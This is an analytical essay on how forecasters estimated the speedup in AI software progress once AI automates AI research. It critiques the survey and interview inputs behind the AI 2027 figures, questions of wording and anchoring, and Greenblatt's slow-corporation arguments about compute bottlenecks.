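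The forecasters call their reduction for lost diversity a wild guess, and it nearly cancels the gain from quality. At the midpoint, replacing the sped-up and copied staff with an equal number of copies of the best researcher would make progress only about 1.2 times faster (2.5 × 0.49). Such a small gain is surprising, but possible if researchers often depend on colleagues to notice what they have missed.

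### Adjusting the interviews

The third method starts from Forethought's five interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged the interviewees' answers about overall pace and got about 5x. Averaging the three-year estimates from Researchers 1, 4 and 5 with Researcher 2's 3.3x and Researcher 3's 20x reproduces this figure. Using the ten-year estimates instead also gives 5x, so the mix of time periods hardly affects the average. Leaving out Researcher 3 lowers it to 3.5x.

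The interviewees estimated overall AI progress, but the forecasters wanted software progress, so they doubled the 5x to 10x. On their even split between software and training compute, the exact conversion for an overall speedup of *M* is

software speedup = 2*M* − 1

For an overall speedup of 5x, the formula gives 9x, close to the forecasters' 10x. At 20x the difference is negligible (39x against 40x), but at 1.5x it is large (2x against 3x). Doubling would even turn no speedup into a 2x software speedup. Applying the formula to each of the five answers and then averaging the results gives 8.4x.

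The result also depends on how much of current progress comes from compute. If only a third did, software progress would have to be 7x faster to make overall progress 5x faster.

Finally, the forecasters multiplied the 10x by the same 2.5 as before, because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary colleagues rather than of the best one. This gives 25x, or 24x in their simulation. Starting from 8.4x would have given 21x, a small change compared with an interval of 5x to 112x.

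### A company with only its best people

The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25x. The forecasters had guessed 4x beforehand. For differences in research taste alone, the median was 3.25x. The forecasters don't mention compute when they paraphrase the question, but they later describe the result as applying to a fixed compute budget.

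Real companies already employ some of the best people, so replacing everyone with the best would speed them up by less than 6.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway between the two imaginary ones. Because speedups multiply, they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. A real company would then be 2.5 times as fast as one with only median people, and a company with only the best would be 2.5 times as fast as the real one.

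The survey did not ask where a real company falls between one with only median people and one with only the best, and the forecasters' assumption about this greatly affects the result. Elsewhere in their report, they assume that ability within a company follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people are far above the median. If the best person is one in a thousand and a company's progress depends on the average ability of its staff, a real company would be only about 1.2 times as fast as one with only median people, and replacing everyone with the best would make it 5.2 times as fast. Using 5.2 instead of 2.5, both surviving methods would give a little over 50x.

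The forecasters' 2.5x is more plausible if the best people contribute much more than an average would suggest. They probably do, since they often decide what everyone else works on, but a median of eight answers isn't enough to show how much more.

The survey changed the forecast only modestly. If the forecasters had kept their own guess of 4x, its square root would have been 2, and both methods would have given about 20x.

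### Why the two methods agree

Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted the second and third methods more than the first, and noted that these two had "surprisingly converged to a similar answer". They therefore settled on 25x. But both methods include the factor of 2.5, so their agreement isn't evidence that this factor is right.

The agreement also depends on the guess about diversity, which the forecasters applied only to the compute poll. Both methods use the same definition of the superhuman AI researcher, so the adjustment should apply to both or to neither. If it applies to both, the poll gives 26x and the interviews give 12x. If it applies to neither, they give 53x and 25x. Either way, the results differ by about a factor of two.

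The same gap appears if we compare only the part that both methods estimate separately, which is the speedup from a lab with thirty copies of each existing researcher working thirty times as fast. The poll gives 21x (7 × 3) and the interviews give 10x. The copies are as varied as the original staff, so there is no reason to subtract anything for lost diversity.

A twofold difference is small for such rough estimates, so the two sources still support each other a little. But they represent eleven people, and the forecasters themselves chose the factor of 3 for extra workers and the adjustment to the Slack median, both of which went into the 21x. They may have known the interview results when they chose them.

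### Using the surveys for AI beyond the best human

The forecasters also used the quality survey to estimate the 250x speedup for the next stage. They defined the AI at that stage as exceeding the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. They used the survey's 3.25x ratio for research taste alone, reasoning that engineering would no longer hold research back by then. Twice the gap means multiplying by this ratio twice, which gives about 10x, and 10 times 25x is 250x.

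Squaring the ratio magnifies any error in it. The same calculation would give 100x if the true ratio for taste were 2x, and 625x if it were 5x. A survey of eight people could plausibly produce either ratio.

The calculation also assumes that an improvement beyond the best human is worth as much as an equal improvement below that level. The forecasters later surveyed twelve people about research taste, which gives a partial check. They compared the gap between the best researcher and one at the 90th percentile with the gap between the best and the median. Per standard deviation, the two gaps were almost the same size, with a median ratio of 1.01 if respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

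Each standard deviation seems to multiply taste by about the same amount. In the AI Futures Model, the best of a thousand researchers has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. If each standard deviation multiplies taste equally, a researcher at the 90th percentile has about 1.7 times the median's taste, and the best has about 2.2 times the taste of the one at the 90th percentile.

The twelve survey answers are about human researchers, so they can't show whether the pattern continues for AI that is better than any human. If it continued at the same rate, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about fifty times the median researcher's taste, but no such researcher is known. The AI Futures Model extends the pattern beyond the human range, but with an upper limit on taste that makes the gains shrink as AI approaches it.

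### Davidson and Houlden's range

Davidson and Houlden used much of the same material for their own model of a software explosion. They considered several estimates of how much faster software progress would be immediately after AI automated all AI research. Their definition of full automation is essentially Forethought's scenario.

| Basis of the estimate | Software speedup |
|---|---|
| Interviewees' direct answers | 10x |
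| Interviewees' estimates of separate gains | 28x |
| Poll about reduced compute | 21x |
| Simple economic model | 15x |

The first two figures, 10x and 28x, are the interview averages of 5x and 14x, doubled to convert overall progress to software progress. The 21x matches the first two steps of Kokotajlo and Lifland's second method. The 15x matches an elasticity of 0.5 for faster researchers and 0.3 for more researchers, the values implied by Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions. With those values, making researchers 30 times faster speeds up progress by 5.5x and having 30 times as many speeds it up by 2.8x, which multiply to about 15x.

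Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2x to 32x with a median of 8x, which is below all four estimates. They were conservative because weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and made the easier discoveries before full automation arrived. Their distribution gives equal probability to each doubling within the range, so speedups below 4x and above 16x each have a 25% chance.

They also list AI 2027's 417x for the superhuman AI researcher, but not the 25x that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose instead. Leaving out the 25x makes the two forecasts look much further apart than they are. Without its factor of 2.5 for quality, the 25x would be 10x, close to Davidson and Houlden's 8x.

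In the forecasters' model, doubling the initial speedup makes everything afterward happen twice as fast. They hold compute constant and attribute half of recent progress to software, so an 8x software speedup gives four years' worth of overall progress in one year. From their simulations, they estimated a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of overall progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

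### Turning better researchers into more researchers

Davidson and Houlden's initial speedup leaves out improvements in quality, but AI researchers would keep getting more capable afterwards. Davidson accounts for this by converting gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Suppose a small improvement in everyone's ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and tripling the number of researchers would do the same. The model then counts that improvement, and each later one of the same size, as a tripling of the workforce. After six such improvements, the lab has the equivalent of 729 times as many researchers and makes progress about 11 times as fast.

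Taken literally, this is unrealistic, because no number of average researchers could do everything a genius can. Davidson defends the conversion by saying that the extra researchers are only a unit of measurement. It works as long as each improvement in ability helps as much as the one before, the assumption that the survey of twelve people partly checked.

Davidson later compared the model's assumptions with AI 2027's quality survey. The model's median values implied that increasing effective training compute tenfold would make AI capable enough to speed up research 4x. Davidson got only about 1.5x by combining the survey with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one.

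Part of the discrepancy came from a mistake. In a discussion of the calculation, someone pointed out that Davidson had used 2.5x where the right number was 6.25x. The 2.5x figure is for replacing a real company's mixed staff with its best people. But when a lab replaces one AI model with a better one, every copy improves at once, so the relevant comparison is between a company with only median people and one with only the best. Since 6.25 is the square of 2.5, the correction roughly squared the result, from 1.5x to 2.2x.

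That was still well below 4x, and Davidson concluded that the model might give too much weight to improvements in quality. But both inputs are so uncertain that the survey doesn't rule out 4x.

### What the forecasters changed in December 2025

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 models with the AI Futures Model. One of the main reasons was how the old timelines model, which predicted when AI would automate coding, used speedups such as 25x. Whether 25x was the right number had little to do with the decision.

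That model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. But discoveries get harder to find as a field advances. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that would make today's research a million times faster. It would still make very little progress if software were already close to its theoretical limits.

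This error did not affect the 25x figure. When the forecasters estimated that people would need 19 years to reach the next stage, they allowed for discoveries getting harder. AI working 25 times as fast would face the same difficulties, so it is fair to divide the 19 years by the speedup.

The old timelines model also overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. It assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder gives a 5x speedup and there is no speedup at the start, an AI halfway there gives 2.2x. The new model predicts smaller gains there. About half of the difference comes from a bug in the old calculation, and the rest comes from the optimistic assumption. Correcting these gains and allowing for harder discoveries delayed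 the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years. Changes to other inputs, including adding experiment compute, brought the total delay to about five years.

The forecasters also now call the speedup "uplift" instead of a "progress multiplier". The new name is less misleading because the number measures how much AI helps at one moment, so you can't simply multiply several years of progress by it.

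In a larger change, the new model calculates each stage's speedup from separate estimates for coding and research taste instead of assigning it directly. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labor would give an uplift of perhaps 15x before a shortage of experiment compute and good ideas stopped further gains. With that ceiling and the model's median values, thirty copies of each coder working thirty times as fast would speed up research about 3.8x, somewhat less than the 5x in AI 2027.

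Surveys still supply some of the model's inputs, including the gap in taste between median and top researchers. But the forecasters also need to know how quickly AI moves through that gap, which they estimated from how quickly it had passed through the human range in other areas. This estimate is the main reason their new median forecast for the period after automated coding is slower. In AI 2027, each doubling of the uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerated. With Lifland's median values in the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improves. But the uncertainty is large, with taste alone making progress accelerate in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of the simulations, the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027.

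A later direct measurement conflicts with that slower estimate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight AI research tasks, and had the same AI coder run everyone's experiments. They measured taste by how little compute a participant needed to match the best expert's result. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

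If that trend carried over to research at the leading labs, the AI Futures Model's probability that taste alone could make progress accelerate would rise from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. Their tasks use a single chip and provide quick, clear scores, while much of a lab's research does neither. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The problem in each task is also already chosen, so the 2.3x doesn't measure the part of taste used to decide what to work on.

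## How do wording, reference numbers and the choice of respondents change the answers?

Forecasters have combined answers to questions about thirty copies of each employee, a tenth of the compute, and a company with only its best people, which differ in more than their numbers. Some respondents didn't estimate a speedup, because METR (2025) asked them in its forecasting pilot for the probability that progress would pass a threshold.

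| Question and sample size | What changes | Compute | Chips for the extra labor | Whose progress | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's interviews (5) | 30 copies of each person, each 30 times as fast | Grows on trend | Come on top of the normal supply, but the script says so only in reply to a question | One past project, then the leading labs | Time needed |
| Compute polls reported by Kokotajlo and Lifland (185 and 6) | Compute, to 10 times or a tenth of today's | Is the thing that changes | No extra labor | The respondent's own research | Rate |
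| Their survey on researcher quality (8) | Everyone as good as the best person, or as the median one | Absent from their paraphrase | No extra labor | One company | Rate |
| AI Impacts' question on halved inputs (71 in 2016) | Half the researcher effort for a decade | Not mentioned | No extra labor | The whole field | Share of progress lost |
| METR's pilot (18) | The research ability of AI | Free to grow | Any, since compute is not fixed | The whole field | Probability of a 3x speedup |

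Answers can depend on whether respondents assume that the AI copies supplying the extra labor use chips that would otherwise run experiments. If the elasticity of compute is 0.40, someone who assumes that the copies take half the experiment chips should give a speedup about a quarter lower than someone who assumes they take none.

### How the same beliefs can give 2x and 10x

Suppose two researchers with the same views are asked, "How much faster would AI progress go with thirty times the research labor and the same compute?" Both think that people working thirty times as fast would make software progress ten times as fast, and that thirty times as many people would make it only 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten) because of the parallel penalty. Both also attribute half of overall progress to training compute, which they expect to keep growing on trend.

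The first researcher takes the question to be about faster people and better software, and answers 10x. The second takes it to be about more people and overall progress, and answers 2.1x (half of 3.2 plus half of 1). A forecaster who took the geometric mean of their answers would get 4.6x, which isn't an estimate for either version of the question.

Uncertain people may also give different answers depending on whether they estimate a time or a speedup. For example, someone might think ten years of progress would take either one year or five, with equal probability. The average time is three years, which is a speedup of about 3.3x. But the two possible speedups are 10x and 2x, which average 6x. Asking for a median avoids this problem, because the median time always corresponds to the median speedup.

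Asking how long progress would take also encourages coarse rounding. A person who answers in whole years can say that three years of progress would take two years or one, so the only possible speedups are 1.5x and 3x. Researchers 1 and 5 gave those answers in Forethought's interviews.

The pace that respondents use for comparison can be vague too. "The current pace" may mean the last few months to one person and the last decade to another. METR's pilot instead used the pace from 2018 to 2024, and people can remember what changed in those years.

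"Faster" can have more than one meaning. In METR's 2026 survey on AI tools, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in minutes instead of days, but gain little if the project didn't need one. In the AI 2027 survey of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, at least two respondents didn't distinguish a gain in labor from a gain in overall progress, judging by the other answers.

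### The pull of the numbers in the question

People's estimates tend to move toward whatever number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. This effect is called anchoring. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Participants typically said 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65.

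Reference numbers, or anchors, can pull estimates up or down. In a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, people who saw no reference number gave a median of 800 miles for the length of the Mississippi. The median was 300 miles among people who had first considered whether the river was longer than 70 miles, and 1,500 miles among those who had considered the same question with 2,000 miles. One explanation is that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, once they reach a number that seems plausible.

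Anchoring is among the more reliable effects in psychology. When 36 laboratories repeated 13 psychological studies with 6,344 people, they found a stronger anchoring effect than in the original experiment, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Experts are also more likely to give higher estimates when they start with a higher anchor, according to *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert judgment into probabilities.

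Forethought's script has several possible anchors. The interviewer mentions thirty copies and thirtyfold speed, but not their product, 900. An interviewee who starts from 30x and adjusts down for the shortage of compute may stop at 20x, while one who starts from today's pace and adjusts up for the copies may stop at 2x. Anchoring could therefore widen the disagreement between interviewees as well as shift their average. Asking for a time adds another anchor, because someone who starts from ten years and adjusts down too little will give too long a time, and so too low a speedup.

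The compute polls could have a similar problem. The Slack median for a cut to 10% of today's compute was 0.6x, close to the midpoint between 10% and 100%. People with no strong view might choose something in the middle. If they did, the implied elasticity of compute would depend on the size of the cut in the question. Choosing the exact midpoint gives 0.26 for a cut to 10%, but 0.15 for a cut to 1%. With six respondents, the closeness to the midpoint could easily be chance.

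Answer options can also act as reference numbers. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), another review, lists "range-frequency" bias, a tendency to spread answers across the available categories, among the main hazards of expert judgment. The Twitter poll gave people a short list of options. An answer of 5x looks extreme if the highest option in such a list is "more than 2x", but moderate if the list runs to 50x.

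Examples can have enormous effects when people have little idea of the right size. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the question was asked. The low estimates came from people who saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Both the examples and the answer format changed, so anchoring may not explain the whole difference. Tiny probabilities are also unusually hard to judge, so there is no reason to expect as large an effect on estimates of speedups.

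No published study appears to have tested how changing the reference number affects answers to the question about research labor. A good test would give everyone the same scenario, because people asked about a hundred times the labor ought to give higher answers than people asked about ten times. Before asking for their estimates, it would ask half the respondents whether the speedup would be above or below 2x and the other half whether it would be above or below 50x. If answers vary as much as they did among Forethought's five interviewees, the test would need about 35 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold effect.

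### One estimate or several multiplied together?

Forethought's interviewer suggested four specific ways around the compute bottleneck but no specific bottlenecks. The script includes the question "Any other bottlenecks you haven't mentioned?", but answering no to that is easier than dismissing four concrete ideas. A later question, about gains that avoid bottlenecks, gives "as much progress as would normally take 5 years" as a sample answer.

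These suggestions may have raised the estimates, because gains that are easy to imagine can seem larger or more likely than they are. They may also have made the estimates more accurate, since someone answering quickly might not think of smaller experiments or better debugging. To separate these effects, an interviewer could instead read half the participants a list of obstacles, such as the time it takes to train a new model or the scarcity of real-world data.

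The interviewees' separate gains multiply to 14x on average, compared with about 5x for their direct answers. The table shows where the gap comes from. The direct answers are for three years of progress where the researcher gave a three-year figure.

| Researcher | Separate gains multiplied together | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 16x from four gains that were not on the interviewer's list | 3.3x |
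| 3 | 400x to 20,000x | 20x |
| 4 | 4x to 25x, before a massive gain from smaller experiments | 10x |
| 5 | 1.4x to 1.5x | 3x |

Researcher 1 was nearly consistent, and Researcher 5's separate gains multiply to less than the direct answer. Researcher 3 has by far the largest gap and dominates the average. If the 14x average includes Researcher 3 at about 2,800x, the geometric midpoint of that researcher's range, the other four average only 3.7x, close to the 3.5x average of their direct answers. The comparison of 14x with 5x is therefore weak evidence that researchers in general contradict themselves.

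Errors grow quickly when they multiply. Someone who overestimates each of four gains by 30% will overestimate the total by a factor of 2.9, about the gap between 5x and 14x.

Respondents can make such errors when the gains overlap. One interviewee counted misguided experiments as bugs. Someone who does this might value removing bugs at 2x and then count much of the same improvement again under better experiment design.

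Most of the separate estimates cover only the experimental part of a project. That should make the gap larger, so it doesn't explain the gap either, because the copies do everything else 30 times as fast. If experiments normally take half the project's time and go 14 times as fast, while the rest goes 30 times as fast, the whole project goes 19 times as fast.

The list may omit both bottlenecks and gains. Once experiments go 14 times as fast, coordination between teams, or something else that hardly mattered before, may become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that their list for the superhuman coder leaves out building richer and more challenging training environments, which would make models more capable without any new scientific insight.

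The direct answers are the better guide to the total. A person answering directly can allow for obstacles they sense but can't name, and one wild guess about a single gain can't raise the answer a hundredfold. But the direct answers are still quick guesses, and the separate estimates help show what people disagree about. An interviewer could improve both by showing each person their two totals and asking them to resolve the difference. Researcher 3 might then have raised the 20x total, or decided that the gain from better allocation of resources would be far less than 100x.

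### Framing effects in the large surveys

AI Impacts has measured how wording affects AI researchers' forecasts, but not their forecasts of speedups. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of two formats for questions about when AI would reach a milestone. Half estimated the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

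Respondents should give the same forecast whether they estimate years or probabilities, but in 2023 the two formats produced different dates for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who estimated years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers of those who estimated probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found later dates when respondents estimated probabilities.

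The answers differed even more between a question about tasks and one about occupations. The combined forecast from 1,714 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The forecast from 774 respondents gave an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. An occupation is arguably a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the questions. Only the version about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the version about occupations began by having people consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may also have associated occupations with physical work, or imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question was only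 about feasibility.

Other changes in wording made little difference. Three versions of a question about human extinction had medians of 5% or 10%. Adding an example about bias to a description of AI safety research had no detectable effect on how much priority 1,329 people thought society should give it. Forecasters therefore can't tell which ambiguities distort the answers without testing them.

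Technical training evidently doesn't prevent framing effects. The twofold difference in years doesn't imply a twofold difference in speedups, but if asking for a time instead of a rate had an effect that large, it could explain the whole difference between the compute poll and Forethought's interviews in the 25x forecast.

### Who gets asked

People who use little compute will naturally expect to lose little without it. In a survey of AI researchers by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, those who used more compute were more worried that a lack of it would limit their contributions. This tendency probably affected the answers to the Slack poll of safety researchers.

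A poll could largely avoid this problem by asking respondents how much compute their own work uses. With a larger sample, forecasters could see how the answers change with compute use and estimate what the heaviest users would say. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess this when they lowered 0.6x to 0.4x.

Recruiting through personal networks can also leave out sceptics. Forethought's interviewees had learned about the scenario by email, and the interviewer told them that the results would probably appear on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Researchers who consider the scenario silly would be less likely to be in the interviewers' networks or to accept the invitation. Field and colleagues recruited ten of their 25 participants through connections and referrals. They tried to counter the bias by asking for people who might disagree, but participants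 said that their own colleagues tended to share their views, so each referral may have added less independent evidence than it seems.

AI Impacts took more precautions. It wrote to every author it could reach from a set of top publication venues, kept the topic vague in the invitation, and paid people to respond, according to its *FAQ* on its survey methods. But in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face speculates that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to have their voices heard. Seniority could affect answers to speedup questions because junior researchers know how long their own code takes to write, while managers know which experiments are never run for lack of chips.

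Staff at the leading labs know the most about the question. They have seen how long experiments wait for chips, and how often a promising small result fails at a larger scale. But much of what they know is secret. Forethought's interviewer promised not to ask for sensitive information or details of current work, so it is hard for anyone else to check whether an answer rests on good evidence.

Lab staff also have a stake in the answer, but it doesn't bias them all in the same direction. An employee who owns shares in the company may like the idea of very fast progress. One who fears an intelligence explosion may prefer to believe that a shortage of chips will prevent it. This may have been true of the interviewee who was glad to hear about the compute bottleneck. Outsiders have less money at stake but know less about large experiments. With samples of five to eight people, forecasters can't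 tell how much of the spread in answers comes from differences in knowledge and how much from motives.

### A clearer question

A question for researchers at a leading lab could run as follows:

> Suppose everyone who does research at your company, and the AI tools they use, work ten times as fast from tomorrow. Nobody's judgment improves except through having more time to think, and the number of staff and AI agents stays the same. The faster tools run on extra chips that can do nothing else. With or without this change, the company's other chips stay the same in number and speed, and are split between experiments and other uses as they are today. Other companies carry on as normal. After your company has had six months to reorganize its work, how many times as fast would its software improve over the following month, compared with its pace at the end of a normal month today? Software means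 the algorithms, data and methods that get more capability from the same compute. An answer of 1 means no change. What are your median estimate and 80% range, and how did you reach them?

The phrase "works ten times as fast" rules out a larger staff, so the parallel penalty doesn't affect the answer. The AI tools must speed up too, because people who depend on AI to write their code would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for it. The sentence about judgment excludes gains from hiring or building better researchers, which forecasters estimate separately.

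The extra chips ensure that faster labor takes nothing away from experiments. Keeping the other chips at today's number and speed stops respondents from imagining that the company buys more hardware or that each run finishes sooner. Because compute is frozen in both cases, software progress and overall progress are the same, and the question defines software for respondents who miss that. The sentence about other companies makes clear that only one lab speeds up.

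Six months is enough time to change projects, so respondents shouldn't base their answers on the disruption of the first few weeks. Asking about a single month keeps the answer close to the immediate effect, although six fast months would already have used up some of the easy ideas. Using today's pace as the baseline gives everyone the same comparison. Respondents give a rate because asking for a time would add another anchor, and they give a median because it doesn't depend on whether they think in times or rates. Telling them that 1 means no change makes it acceptable to expect no benefit. Leaving out answer options avoids suggesting what is normal, and asking for reasons would reveal respondents who had confused faster work with faster progress.

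The number ten may still anchor respondents' answers, but any wording that removed it would leave the scenario vague. A separate group could answer the same question about ten times as many people working at normal speed, and comparing the two groups' answers would show how large respondents think the parallel penalty is. Forecasters could also do as AI Impacts does and ask test respondents to talk through what they think each question means before the survey begins.

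## Do the answers hold when the question is asked in reverse?

Researchers can imagine a lab with far less labor than today's as well as one with far more. In 2025, in the comments on Forethought's essay about compute bottlenecks, Ryan Greenblatt used the case with less labor to argue against low ceilings on how much more labor could speed up progress. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, already doubted the ceiling of about 6x that follows from the manufacturing estimate of ρ, but Greenblatt thought the calculation itself was confused.

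Greenblatt imagines a company with all of OpenAI's chips and a staff of aliens whose brains work ten times slower than ours, and the best of whom is only about as good a researcher as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that this company might make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff think ten times faster than OpenAI's, and are all as good as its best researcher, should perhaps progress ten times faster or more. It would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better labor stopped at the level OpenAI happens to have reached.

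Greenblatt also describes a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a median employee and thinks ten times slower. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, Bob could calculate that unlimited superintelligent researchers would progress at most 5.7 times as fast as he does. This is absurd, because ordinary AI companies already progress much more than 5.7 times as fast as Bob would.

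### Where the gains flatten

With the same values, a lab with a tenth of today's labor would be 4.1x slower, while one with ten times the labor would be only 2.4x faster. The table shows results for different starting points. It assumes today's lab has 1,000 researchers, so Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labor.

| Labor compared with today's lab | Pace compared with today's lab | α at that lab | Further speedup from unlimited labor |
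|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 (Bob) | 1/1,900 | 0.02 | about 11,000x |
| 1/10 | 1/4.1 | 0.28 | 23x |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.7x |
| 10 | 2.4x | 0.72 | 2.3x |

All four labs are on the same curve and have the same maximum pace. Bob mistakenly used 0.5 for α, the weight on compute at a lab's current mix of inputs. He has far more chips than he can use, so his α is close to zero. Anyone who sets α to 0.5 assumes that the gains start to flatten at their own lab. The ceiling would be 20x if today's α were 0.3 and 2.4x if it were 0.7.

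Davidson replied that Bob would notice his mistake, because nobody in his world would pay for more chips. Today's labs pay top researchers very well, and their researchers still ask for more compute, so both inputs must matter. Other commenters questioned this evidence. One argued that salaries weren't that high, and that famous researchers are valuable partly because they attract investors. Another later noted that pay at Meta seemed to be within a factor of ten of its spending on compute. If spending reflected how much each input contributes, a tenfold gap would put α at about 0.9 and the ceiling even lower. But companies can't simply buy faster or much better people, so salaries may understate what such people would add.

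Greenblatt also argued from history. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while labor has grown by three or four. If α is 0.5 today and ρ has been −0.4 throughout, compute was so scarce in 2012 that 1% more researchers would have sped up progress by only about 0.02%. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, that half the researchers would have made 70% of the progress, implies a speedup of about 0.5%. Davidson found the historical argument compelling and concluded that ρ must be above −0.2 in this simple version of the formula.

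Another commenter objected that compute has become much cheaper, so labs would have bought more of it per researcher even if the two inputs were poor substitutes. That is true, but if they were poor substitutes, compute's share of lab budgets would also have shrunk, and Greenblatt thinks it clearly hasn't.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) turns the argument into a comparison of three companies. It represents differences in thinking speed by giving each company a different amount of time. All three get the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

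| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company's after rapid hiring | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

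NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Readers first estimate how long NormalCorp would need to match SlowCorp's week of progress. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses at most a tenth of its year, which makes SlowCorp at least 10x slower than NormalCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to or larger than the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least 10x. Greenblatt's best guess for this speedup is 20x.

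Only the number of staff changes by different factors, fivefold on the way down and fiftyfold on the way up. This allows for a parallel penalty that gets worse as a company grows. If effective labor scales with the number of people to the power 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, the change in staff alone changes effective labor by a factor of about three in each step. The fiftyfold difference in speed brings that factor to about 150, before counting quality.

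SlowCorp's slowness doesn't by itself show that AutomatedCorp would be fast. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, SlowCorp would be 36x slower than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be only 4.1x faster. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be extremely slow. When α is 0.5, the slowdown from dividing labor by a given factor, multiplied by the speedup from multiplying labor by the same factor, always equals that factor (here, 36 × 4.1 ≈ 150), so a larger slowdown implies a smaller speedup.

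The inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp works only if the elasticity is about the same on both sides of NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this assumption by imagining aliens who are as slow as SlowCorp's staff. The aliens could imagine the same three companies, and their AutomatedCorp would be much like our NormalCorp. Unless we have evidence that our position differs from theirs, we should expect about the same multiplier as they would get.

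The comparison is unfair to SlowCorp in one respect. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for a normal training run. If AI research had always depended on such slow people, companies would have developed shorter training runs, spread over more chips, and automated much more of their testing. With those methods, SlowCorp would be much faster than with today's. AutomatedCorp would have decades of its own time to adapt, so it should be compared with a SlowCorp that has also adapted. The commenter had no idea how fast that company would be.

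### Could today's labs be where the gains flatten?

Companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, so neither input should be very scarce. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but one with a hundred times the water would grow little more. If labs are balanced in this way, we should expect extra labor at fixed compute to help less than lost labor hurts. Aliens who could choose their own staff and chips would also be near a balance point, although a different one. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because compute has varied so widely since AlexNet and companies can do little to buy speed. I think the wheat argument makes the asymmetry look less like a coincidence, but we can't tell from it how sharply the gains flatten.

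Davidson's main reply was that the scarce input may be experiments near the size of the largest models. If such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of a leading training run, a lab with ten times the compute of that run could do 1,000 of them. This number has probably not grown over the past decade, while Davidson guesses that labor has grown about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and weaker hires. The ratio of labor to large experiments has therefore changed much less than the ratio of labor to raw compute, so history is compatible with a low ρ.

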